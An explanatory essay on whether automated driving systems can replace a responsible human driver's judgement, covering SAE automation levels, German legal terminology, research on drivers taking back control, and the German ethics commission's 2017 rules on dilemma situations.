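# Can self-driving systems replace a responsible human driver in judging critical traffic situations?

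## The levels of driving automation and what replacing the driver means

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a motor vehicle on public roads. The simplest systems keep a set distance from the car ahead, while the most advanced carry passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Engineers and lawmakers classify these systems by which driving tasks they leave to a human. People disagree most about handing over judgement, which means reading a dangerous situation correctly and doing the right thing in time.

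Both sides of the dispute can cite evidence from public roads. Waymo, a US company, sells rides in cars that have no driver. But regulators still intervene when such cars misread a scene, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them had entered a construction closure. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister took the sceptical view early. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the ministry (BMVI), states that no system could "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver" in weighing the consequences of an accident. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "replace" and "driver" mean.

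### Who watches and who acts

The usual scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A chart for the public summarizes the levels by what the human in the driver's seat has to do (SAE International, 2021). That depends on who must watch the road and who must act when something goes wrong.

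"Driving" here means every real-time task: steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination. "Something goes wrong" means that the system or the vehicle fails, or that the car is about to leave the conditions engineers designed the system for.

| Level | SAE name (2021) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Acts when something goes wrong |
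|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, usually on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

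Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road and respond to hazards. Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise some objects and events. The driver has to notice these and respond, often without any warning.

At Level 3, the system takes over watching the road. The human may look away but must stay receptive, which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm that a person can notice without having monitored it. When the system nears its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes the wheel. The human must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

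A Level 4 system needs no such person. If it fails or is about to leave its permitted conditions, it brings the car to a safe state by itself, so anyone behind the wheel is a passenger and may be asleep. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions, though a Level 5 car might still pull over to wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a human driver would have to.

Engineers call the conditions in which a system can drive its "operational design domain". These conditions can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and geographic boundaries. The difficulty of the driving depends more on this domain than on the level of automation. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build.

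The safe state, called the minimal risk condition, is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach it by pulling onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on or by stopping in its lane. Stopping in a lane with moving traffic may be the best a broken car can do, but it can still endanger the vehicles behind it.

Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, and according to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A level describes whether the designers intended the person or the system to exercise judgement, not how well the system does it. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has a duty to take over, and a Level 4 car that makes a serious mistake is still Level 4.

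The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has new short descriptions of the levels. At Level 4, it now describes human driving as "not needed to mitigate risk". This wording allows a person to help a stranded car on its way, as long as nobody's safety depends on the help.

### The German names

In German, the same words have referred to different levels of automation. In 2017, lawmakers wrote "hoch- oder vollautomatisiert" ("highly or fully automated") into Germany's road traffic act. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the phrase covers only SAE Level 3, and the act uses a separate term, "autonomous driving", for Level 4. The 2017 drafters relied on an older German scale that ran from 0 to 4 and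 had no level for a car that can drive itself everywhere. In January 2026, the federal government proposed replacing the 2017 phrase with "automated driving".

Also in 2017, the ethics commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, the top two levels of its scale. Its German text, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), names the levels differently from SAE, and the translators converted the names.

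| SAE level | Commission, German text | Commission, English text | German road traffic act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | hochautomatisiert | conditionally automated | hoch- oder vollautomatisiert |
| 4 | vollautomatisiert | highly automated | autonom |
| 5 | fahrerlos | self-driving | – |

The translators did not convert the German terms everywhere. Under Rule 17, engineers should make abrupt handovers of control from the system to the human practically unnecessary. The translators translated "hochautomatisiert" there as "highly automated". Readers of the English version will therefore think the rule is about Level 4, but the German word points to Level 3, where handing over to a driver is part of the design.

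The confusion over terms has continued since the commission. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Technische Aspekte des Autonomen Fahrens* (2026) uses "hochautomatisiert" for Level 3. The same researchers' legal briefing, finished on the same day in May 2026, uses "Hochautomatisierung" for Level 4, so the SAE number is a safer guide than the German term.

### From sensor to brake

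A driving system repeats five steps many times a second. It senses the surroundings, classifies the objects in them, predicts how those objects will move, plans a path, and controls the steering, motor and brakes to follow it.

No single type of sensor is good enough for the first step. Cameras capture enough detail to read traffic signs, but dirt, glare and darkness degrade their images. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives precise three-dimensional shapes but cannot read signs, and fog or heavy rain can block its view as they block a camera's. Radar works better in poor visibility, but the strength of its echo depends on the reflecting surface, and engineers long considered it weak at distinguishing kinds of objects. Manufacturers therefore combine several types so that one can compensate for another's weaknesses.

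Suppose a car is passing a parked delivery van at 50 km/h when a person steps out from behind it. The car covers about 14 metres every second, so a half-second delay at any stage of the response means it travels another 7 metres before stopping.

The sensors may miss the pedestrian because the van hides her completely, or because low sun blinds the camera just as her shoulder comes into view. If they do detect a shape, the software may mistake a person bent over a stack of boxes for part of the van's load. It may also identify the pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict that she will wait at the edge of the van. Even if it predicts her movement correctly, it may plan badly and swerve towards a cyclist when braking would have been enough. Wet leaves may also lengthen the stopping distance when the plan is sound.

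A human driver can also fail at each of these points. A good driver slows down before reaching the van because someone may be behind it. Software can do the same if it allows for the possibility that someone is in the area hidden from its sensors.

Some newer systems combine the steps. Jörg Burzer, the head of development at Mercedes-Benz, told a German newspaper in March 2026 that "end-to-end" software, in which one large AI model does the whole job, learns how to react, whereas older software followed predefined standards. He also said the technique makes training considerably faster, a remark cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A single model still has to perform all five tasks, but it can be harder to establish which of them went wrong.

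### Reacting, understanding and choosing

People who ask whether a machine can replace a driver's judgement may mean any of three abilities, which the delivery van can illustrate.

Reacting to a recognised danger is the simplest task to describe. If a person is in plain view in the car's path, the car clearly must brake, and what matters is how soon and how hard. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs this task by definition, because SAE International includes urgent, safety-critical responses in the system's normal operation. Researchers can measure the reaction by comparing a system with an attentive human in the same situation.

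Now suppose the van stands at an angle across the lane with smoke rising behind it, and the person who steps out wears a reflective jacket and holds up a palm. Software could label every object correctly and still miss that the road is closed and that this person has the authority to close it. Understanding an unusual scene takes knowledge of what people are doing and why, and much of that knowledge has little to do with traffic.

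Engineers call such rare situations "corner cases". A 2024 survey by two German research institutes, which Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages summarise, gives rescue workers, drunk pedestrians and people in Halloween costumes as examples, and lists AI's weak grasp of context among the open technical problems. Nobody can test every possible scene in advance, and a Level 4 system has no driver to pass the hard ones to. The institutes nevertheless judged that single companies could solve most of the individual technical problems, and that these already meant at most extra effort or some loss of comfort in particular uses.

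Several of SAE International's examples of human intervention also belong here. In one, a Level 3 car comes upon a crash where emergency crews are directing traffic off the freeway. In another, a Level 4 car encounters unannounced roadworks. The human mainly has to interpret the situation and hardly needs fast reflexes.

Choosing between harms is a separate problem from recognising and understanding a situation. The person may already be too close for the car to stop in time, with a cyclist on the left and a wall on the right that would injure the passengers if the car hit it. Even if the system has recognised and understood everything, somebody will be hurt. The ethics commission called this a dilemma situation, a term that fits any critical situation in which every available action harms someone or something that the law protects. Some of these choices are easy, because nobody would defend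 hitting a person to spare a parked van. The disagreement is about choosing between one life and another, and the commission's remark about the responsible driver comes from its rule on such cases.

Each ability needs its own evidence. A car may brake faster than any human and still drive past the raised palm, and neither fact bears on whether a programmer could justify a rule for the cyclist and the wall. But the abilities interact in practice. A car that slows early because its software allows for someone behind the van will seldom have to choose whom to hit.

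### Drivers and supervisors

A system that replaces the driver may still depend on human judgement if a supervisor remains, who does not drive but must notice trouble and step in. SAE International uses "supervise" more narrowly, for what a driver does at Levels 1 and 2, and still calls that person the driver even when he or she neglects the task. In practice, supervising a Level 2 system is very different from ordinary driving, because the person no longer has steering as a constant reason to look at the road, yet must watch a machine that usually works and be ready to step in when it fails.

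Some supervisors sit in the driver's seat, such as the owner of a Level 2 car or the test driver in a Level 4 prototype. Others work remotely, and the SAE definitions distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver brakes and steers the car in real time, which is not driving automation. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice while the system does all the driving. In one SAE example, a Level 4 car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed.

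A robotaxi that works in a city centre under remote supervision is thus a Level 4 vehicle with no driver, but it may still occasionally rely on a person to interpret a situation. The ethics commission wanted it to be clear at all times whether a system was driverless or a driver kept responsibility and could overrule it. The assistant in the bag example fits neither description well, because he is not driving but his judgement determines what the car does next.

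Remote assistance also depends on the system detecting that it needs help. Under the SAE definition, assistance begins when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, as the car did when it stopped for the bag. If the software wrongly classifies a closed road as open, the car may drive on without requesting help.

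## Experiments on drivers taking back control, 1983 to 2026

A Level 3 car relies on a human to take over in situations its software cannot handle. This works only if someone who has been reading the news can drive competently again within seconds. Psychologists doubted such arrangements long before anyone could test them in a car. Researchers have since measured, mostly in simulators, what happens when the car signals the driver to take over.

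### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automate the routine work and expect an operator to take over when conditions turn abnormal. She argued that designers may automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they still leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that tends to include the worst moments of the job.

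Those moments require skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills, especially finer points such as timing, fade without use. Someone who has spent years monitoring may therefore take over as a novice, just when the process is behaving abnormally and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

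Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

Asking people to monitor the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where very little happened for only about half an hour. Making people keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

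Bainbridge's solution depended on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can keep running for several minutes, a human has time to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators can gain time by responding manually, but only if they practise often on a realistic simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may therefore require the most spending on training.

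Cars do not fit this scheme well. Many dangers on a motorway develop within seconds, and Bainbridge would have left such failures to the machine. A car can stop more easily than an aircraft in flight, but stopping in a live lane creates a new hazard, and ordinary motorists do not rehearse emergencies on simulators. Owners of Level 3 cars still drive by hand wherever the system does not work, so their steering and braking skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's manual skills. However, they lose awareness of the surrounding traffic on every automated trip.

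### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers describe a driver who has lost that picture as "out of the loop". They long used the phrase loosely, some for people who had taken their hands off the wheel and others for people who had stopped paying attention. A working group from universities, research institutes and carmakers on three continents then agreed on definitions, published in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019). These depend on whether a person physically controls the car and whether they monitor the driving situation. A driver in the loop does both. A driver on the loop monitors without controlling, as the human should at Level 2. Anyone who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even if their hands are on the wheel.

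Monitoring in this sense requires situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On a motorway, a driver may see brake lights, understand that a queue has formed, and foresee that the lorry behind will have trouble stopping. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the brake lights at once but needs longer to assess the lorry, because they have to find it in the mirror and watch how fast it is closing.

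Merat and colleagues credit Endsley and Kiris (1995) and Kaber and Endsley (1997) with formalising the idea. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they had lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had already shown that pilots who had handed over control were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had been flying by hand.

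Level 2 relies on a driver who stays "on the loop", monitoring the situation with little else to do, while Level 3 deliberately takes the driver out of the loop. Merat and colleagues left open whether drivers can return to the loop immediately. They suggested that drivers might have to keep monitoring to remain receptive to a takeover request, which would remove most of Level 3's benefit to buyers. They also cautioned that much of the evidence came from aviation, and called for studies on real roads and over longer periods.

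### A crash five or seven seconds ahead

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, Technical University of Munich and BMW, 2013) tested how much notice a distracted driver needs to take back control. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a self-driving car at 120 km/h on a simulated three-lane motorway. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up.

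Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven. They could brake to a halt or move to the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check to know that. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone.

The team counted a movement as deliberate once a driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. With five seconds to take over, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. They used more than half of the two extra seconds before acting and the rest for the manoeuvre.

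Three drivers with the shorter time budget came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. If another car had been in the blind spot, some drivers might have hit it while avoiding the first collision.

The strongest acceleration after the request measures how violent each manoeuvre was. It averaged 6.8 m/s² in the five-second group and 5.7 m/s² in the seven-second group, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for people who had been driving by hand. So even with seven seconds and an alarm, distracted participants swerved and braked much harder than manual drivers who had five seconds and no alarm. The two distracted groups did not differ reliably on this measure, so the experiment is better evidence that being out of the loop impairs drivers' responses than that two more seconds improve them. Gold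 and colleagues also had a small sample of 28 distracted people and 13 manual drivers after exclusions.

For the first few seconds after a Level 3 car hands back control, the driver handles the road considerably worse than someone who has been driving manually all along. People who say that a machine cannot replace a responsible driver usually picture the manual driver.

### Hands return before understanding

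Germany's first law on Level 3 cars required the federal government to evaluate it. As far as the government knew, no manufacturer had applied for approval of such a car by early 2021, so its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2021) summarised research instead. In several of the experiments it covers, drivers acted sooner and drove worse.

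Feldhütter and colleagues gave tired drivers in a simulator five or six seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those given five seconds made their first movement earlier but took over less well, mainly because they braked too hard. Klamroth and colleagues observed much the same on real motorways. In denser traffic, drivers took over faster but no better, and their steering tended to be less even. Their eye movements showed that they had not adequately checked the mirrors and blind spot before or during the takeover. The team recommended that cars help drivers with these checks by monitoring the road behind.

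Better warnings solve only part of the problem. Walch and colleagues combined symbols and written prompts with a sound, partly to stop people from making hasty first movements. Some participants still intervened before they had looked at the traffic. In another simulator experiment, Petermann-Stock and colleagues had a car ahead brake and measured how long people with various distractions took to respond. They concluded that the system should keep driving for five to ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. They also found signs that drivers were still taking in the situation after they had taken the wheel.

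Drivers can resume steering sooner than they can judge the traffic around them. In simulators, they typically look at the road within a second of a request to take over and touch the wheel within two. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, which compares requests at 5 and 50 seconds' notice, summarises earlier findings that people can steady the car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that tactical decisions benefit from a longer handover. Holding a lane is a practised routine, while deciding whether to leave it requires knowing which other road users are nearby and what they are about to do.

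Drivers can watch the road with their hands on the wheel and still fail to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, with Volvo Cars, published test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable but imperfect car for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected a problem. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the threat but, because of their expectations, did not grasp that they had to act.

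### What averages leave out

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times for different conditions. Those means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The team compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what lengthens or shortens takeover time.

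| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

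The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established, and much of it probably comes from the movement required. The driver has to put the device down and move both hands to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to intervene quickly from their motivation to do so, which matters when interpreting the effect of the time budget. The average near 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seats, so a long takeover can be more careful than a short one made in alarm.

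The figure of 2.72 seconds is also an average of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in a lecture on the same data, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual people could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They added that the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

The average time drivers take to regain control does not show how many respond too late. In a hypothetical group where every driver takes three seconds, nobody exceeds a ten-second time budget. In another, 95 per cent take 2.5 seconds and 5 per cent take 12.5, so the average is still three seconds but one driver in twenty is late. If cars made 100,000 takeover requests a day, the second group's rate would mean 5,000 late responses.

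Real takeover times have a slow tail of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also found that groups with longer average takeover times tended to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82). Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more.

Takeover times vary most when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and asked them to take over in ordinary conditions. Their takeover times were longer and more varied when they were reading. The engineering magazine Eureka reported in *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* that the participants were aged 20 to 52, travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h), and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

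The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reported the research team's conclusion that designers should look at the whole range of takeover times as well as the average. A later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, repeated the point that a system built for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

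### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

In 2012 simulator work by Damböck and colleagues, summarised by the Bundesregierung, drivers who had eight seconds to take back control performed about as well on average as in manual driving. Some still made mistakes, so the researchers wanted a safety margin added. Zhang and colleagues discuss two literature reviews with similar figures. According to one, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate. The UN regulation on the first Level 3 systems also sets a minimum of ten seconds before a car may begin to stop because its driver has not responded.

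At 130 km/h, a speed Germany proposed to allow for such systems on motorways, a car travels 130 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in a ten-second budget. The table shows how much of that distance the car covers before different drivers first steer or brake.

| Driver | Time to first action | Distance covered | Left of 361 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all experiments (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 98 m | 263 m |
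| The same, plus the effect of a handheld device | 4.05 s | 146 m | 215 m |
| Slow driver in an emergency, estimated from Gold and colleagues | 6.31 s | 228 m | 133 m |
| Slowest driver without time pressure (Eureka) | 25.7 s | 928 m | none |

The third row is an estimate. In the seven-second group of the BMW experiment, people began to steer after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. Two standard deviations above the average is 6.31 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 44 would take longer than that. The true share is probably larger because the distribution has a long tail. The calculation rests on only thirteen people, so it gives no more than an order of magnitude.

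Suppose the lane is blocked at the end of the 361 metres and the driver decides to stop. The required deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the remaining distance. The average driver needs about 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. The slow driver needs 4.9 m/s², just under the 5 m/s² above which the UN regulation treats a manoeuvre as an emergency. The slowest driver would have taken control nearly 570 metres past the obstacle. That driver was in no hurry and would probably have taken over sooner with a wreck in view, so the last row shows an outer limit and does not predict behaviour in an emergency.

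The driver's first movement only begins the response. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds may not yet know whether the next lane is free, and has to find out within the remaining distance.

To give the driver ten seconds, the system must recognise the problem 361 metres away. It can do this easily if the approved stretch of motorway ends at a known junction, but not if a vehicle ahead swerves aside and reveals a wreck, as in the BMW simulator, because the vehicle blocks the sensors' view until then. The car then has to brake or steer by itself, as Bainbridge recommended for fast failures and as the UN regulation requires. The German ethics commission's rule against abrupt handovers fits this approach. A human in reserve is therefore useful mainly for problems that the system can detect well in advance.

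### Drowsiness after 20 minutes

In most of these experiments, drivers were awake when they were asked to take back control. Ko-HAF, a research project funded by the German economics ministry, studied how longer trips with a Level 3 system affect drivers. In one of the experiments that the Bundesregierung describes, Frey recorded people's brain activity on a test track in a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden human drives while the participant believes the car drives itself. When people had nothing else to do, their tiredness had risen the most, on average, after about 20 minutes.

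Feldhütter found similar results in simulator experiments. Just under half of the participants became tired about half an hour into a monotonous trip, and roughly a quarter showed strong signs of fatigue or briefly fell asleep. When they had to take over, the tired participants braked too hard, chose unsuitable paths and crashed more often than the others. Their tiredness set in close to the half-hour limit from the old vigilance experiments, although Feldhütter's participants did not have to watch for anything.

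An interesting task helps limit drivers' fatigue. Schömig and colleagues waited until people in a simulator had reached a set level of fatigue, then gave some of them a task unrelated to driving. Those people stopped getting more tired, while the others became markedly more tired. Frey also found that fatigue increased less on the test track when people had something motivating to do.

Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a driver with nothing to do gets sleepy and a driver holding a phone takes more than a second longer to respond. A film on a built-in screen may be a reasonable compromise, since it leaves the hands free and the car can switch it off at the moment of the takeover request, as the UN regulation requires. Collet and colleagues also recommended that the car monitor several signs of the driver's condition and warn a driver who is no longer fit to take over. Such monitoring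 can establish that the driver is awake and in the seat, but the Volvo experiments suggest that it will be harder to establish whether the driver has understood the situation.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in real cars, so the results may not apply to real roads. The realism of the simulator made no significant difference to average takeover times, which is mildly reassuring, but even the most realistic simulator puts no one in physical danger. People might concentrate harder or panic more if their lives were at stake.

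Participants also know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. The BMW employees had practised with the takeover request before the test drive. A second takeover is on average one second faster than a first, so the published times may understate how long a driver needs when an emergency request comes without warning after months of uneventful trips. But a regular user may have answered dozens of harmless requests by then, which would make the movements routine.

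The takeover request also gives drivers in experiments an advantage. Of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, 486 came from conditions in which a signal told people to take over. A real system sends such a signal only if it detects a problem; otherwise, the human has to discover the danger alone. Where researchers could compare the two conditions directly, average takeover times were more than half a second longer without a signal. In several real crashes, no signal alerted the person behind the wheel to the danger.

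Short sessions probably bias the results in both directions. Fifteen minutes is too short for drivers to develop the fatigue that Ko-HAF measured, and far too short for the trust that grows over months with a car that has never failed, so drivers may perform better in the experiments than they would on the road. But it is also too short for them to improve with practice, which may make them perform worse. The distracted drivers in the BMW experiment were under 28 on average, but this is a smaller concern because the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

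*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports on twenty people who drove a set route through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, again in a Wizard of Oz car. They could do as they liked while the system was active. Their transition times fell as they gained experience, so the improvement researchers had seen in simulators also occurs in traffic. An owner's first weeks with an automated car may therefore be the riskiest, and a few supervised practice handovers would be a simple precaution.

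The German drives on public motorways are less encouraging, since drivers neglected their mirrors much as people in simulators had. Klamroth and colleagues also concluded, from these drives and a second series on a test track, that people take longer to resume control in flowing traffic than in stop-and-go traffic. A slow handover is also less dangerous in a traffic jam, because a car at 30 km/h covers only 83 metres in ten seconds. Results from congested roads may therefore overstate how well drivers would take back control from a system that works at 130 km/h.

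None of these road experiments could include a real emergency, because researchers may not put a wreck in front of an unsuspecting driver on a public motorway. Evidence on critical moments comes from simulators, test tracks and investigations of real crashes.

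## The German Ethics Commission's report of June 2017

The German ethics commission compared a programmed car with a "responsible driver", someone capable of moral judgement who decides for themselves in the situation. It asked who may decide whom an unavoidable accident will harm, and did not compare how quickly the driver brakes. Experiments on takeovers, by contrast, compare distracted people with attentive ones.

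### Members and procedure

Alexander Dobrindt, then federal transport minister, appointed the commission in 2016 to draw up ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving ("connected" cars exchange data with each other and with the road network). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The thirteen other members included philosophers, a computer scientist, a former federal public prosecutor, the president of the German academy of engineering, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the criminal law professor Eric Hilgendorf (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). A senior manager from Daimler and another from Volkswagen were also members, as were the heads of the motoring club ADAC and the federation of consumer organisations.

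The full commission first met on 30 September 2016 and held five sessions in all. Its members split into five working groups, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and rode in test vehicles from several manufacturers. Hilgendorf led the group on unavoidable harm.

In Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), a collection of expert comments on the commission's first meeting, commission member Armin Grunwald noted that ordinary traffic killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany. He saw the ethical problem in these deaths and hardly at all in borderline cases.

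The minister, Dobrindt, had already set some limits. Anton Losinger, the bishop on the commission, said in an interview, Bistum Augsburg's *Kein Raum ohne Ethik* (2016), that Dobrindt had put protecting people before protecting property. Dobrindt had also ruled out sorting victims by age or similar features. *Imperfect Solutions to Driverless Car Dilemmas*, a comment from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, criticised these limits because they left open whether a car might drive off a bridge and kill its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The commission adopted both principles, but its members never fully agreed on how to treat the number of victims.

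The commission's members concentrated on cars at Levels 4 and 5. Nobody could yet buy one, but Germany's federal government told parliament that such technologies would become available over the next few years (Bundesregierung, 2017). Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017 (acatech, *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines*, 2017), a day before Germany's first law on Level 3 cars took effect.

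### The twenty rules

The commission summed up its conclusions in twenty rules, and only five of them deal directly with accidents.

| Rules | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Purpose and licensing | Safety comes first. The state licenses and monitors the systems, and only if they promise a positive balance of risks. The law must reconcile freedom of choice with other people's safety. |
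| 5–9 | Accidents | Systems should prevent critical situations. Human life comes before animals and property. Programmers cannot settle genuine dilemmas beyond ethical doubt, and may not sort victims by personal features. |
| 10–12 | Responsibility | Accountability shifts from motorists towards manufacturers, operators and public authorities. The public has a right to information. |
| 13–15 | Networks and data | Central control of all cars is questionable if it permits total surveillance. Systems must withstand attacks, and users decide who receives their data. |
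| 16, 17, 19 | Human and machine | It must always be clear who is in control. Abrupt handovers should practically never be necessary, and in an emergency the car must reach a safe state by itself. |
| 18 | Self-learning systems | They are permissible only if they make driving safer and meet the safety requirements. |
| 20 | Education | Driving lessons and tests should cover automated systems. |

### The wording of rule 8

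In rule 8, the commission said that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation, including "unpredictable" behaviour by the people affected. No rule can therefore settle them clearly, and no program can resolve them in a way that is ethically beyond doubt. The commission said that engineers must design systems to avoid accidents, but cannot equip them to assess an accident's consequences in a complex or intuitive way that would replace a responsible driver's decision or make it in advance.

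In the same rule, the commission states that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts reach such verdicts in retrospect, considering the special circumstances, and the verdicts do not readily translate into general advance assessments or into software. The commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study accidents and other experience with automated vehicles systematically.

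The official English version differs from the German in several places, both in rule 8 and in the explanations that accompany the rules.

| German text | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| nicht eindeutig normierbar | "not be clearly standardized" | impossible to settle by a clear rule |
| sittlich urteilsfähig | "with the moral capacity to make correct judgements" | capable of moral judgement |
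| vorwegnehmen | "anticipate" | make in advance, pre-empt |
| eigenverantwortlicher Fahrer | "driver of a manual vehicle" | a driver who takes responsibility for his own actions |
| grundsätzliche Bevorzugung | "preference always being given" | preference as a general principle |

The word "correct" in the English translation changes the meaning most. In the German, the driver only has to be capable of moral judgement, and a capable person can still judge badly. English readers may think the commission believed that human drivers make the right choice in a crash and machines do not. That would be an odd belief, because a driver may have only half a second to act.

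"Anticipate" can be similarly misleading. The German verb means to take the decision before the driver can, but the English word may suggest that software cannot predict what a driver would do, a problem that more data might solve. The commission was writing about norms, which may be legal or moral, but "standardized" suggests a technical standard for sensors or brakes.

### From a driver's excuse to a general rule

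The legal part of rule 8 relies on a distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable one. A court can hold that a driver acted unlawfully in killing a pedestrian and still excuse the driver from blame because the situation was extreme.

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. What to do in a genuine dilemma depends on details of the situation, including how the people in danger behave.
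2. The law judges a driver's choice afterwards, in light of those details, and may excuse it.
3. An excuse for one person in one situation does not readily become a general rule for future cases.
4. A programmer has to write general rules for future cases.
5. A program therefore cannot replace the responsible driver's decision or make it in advance.

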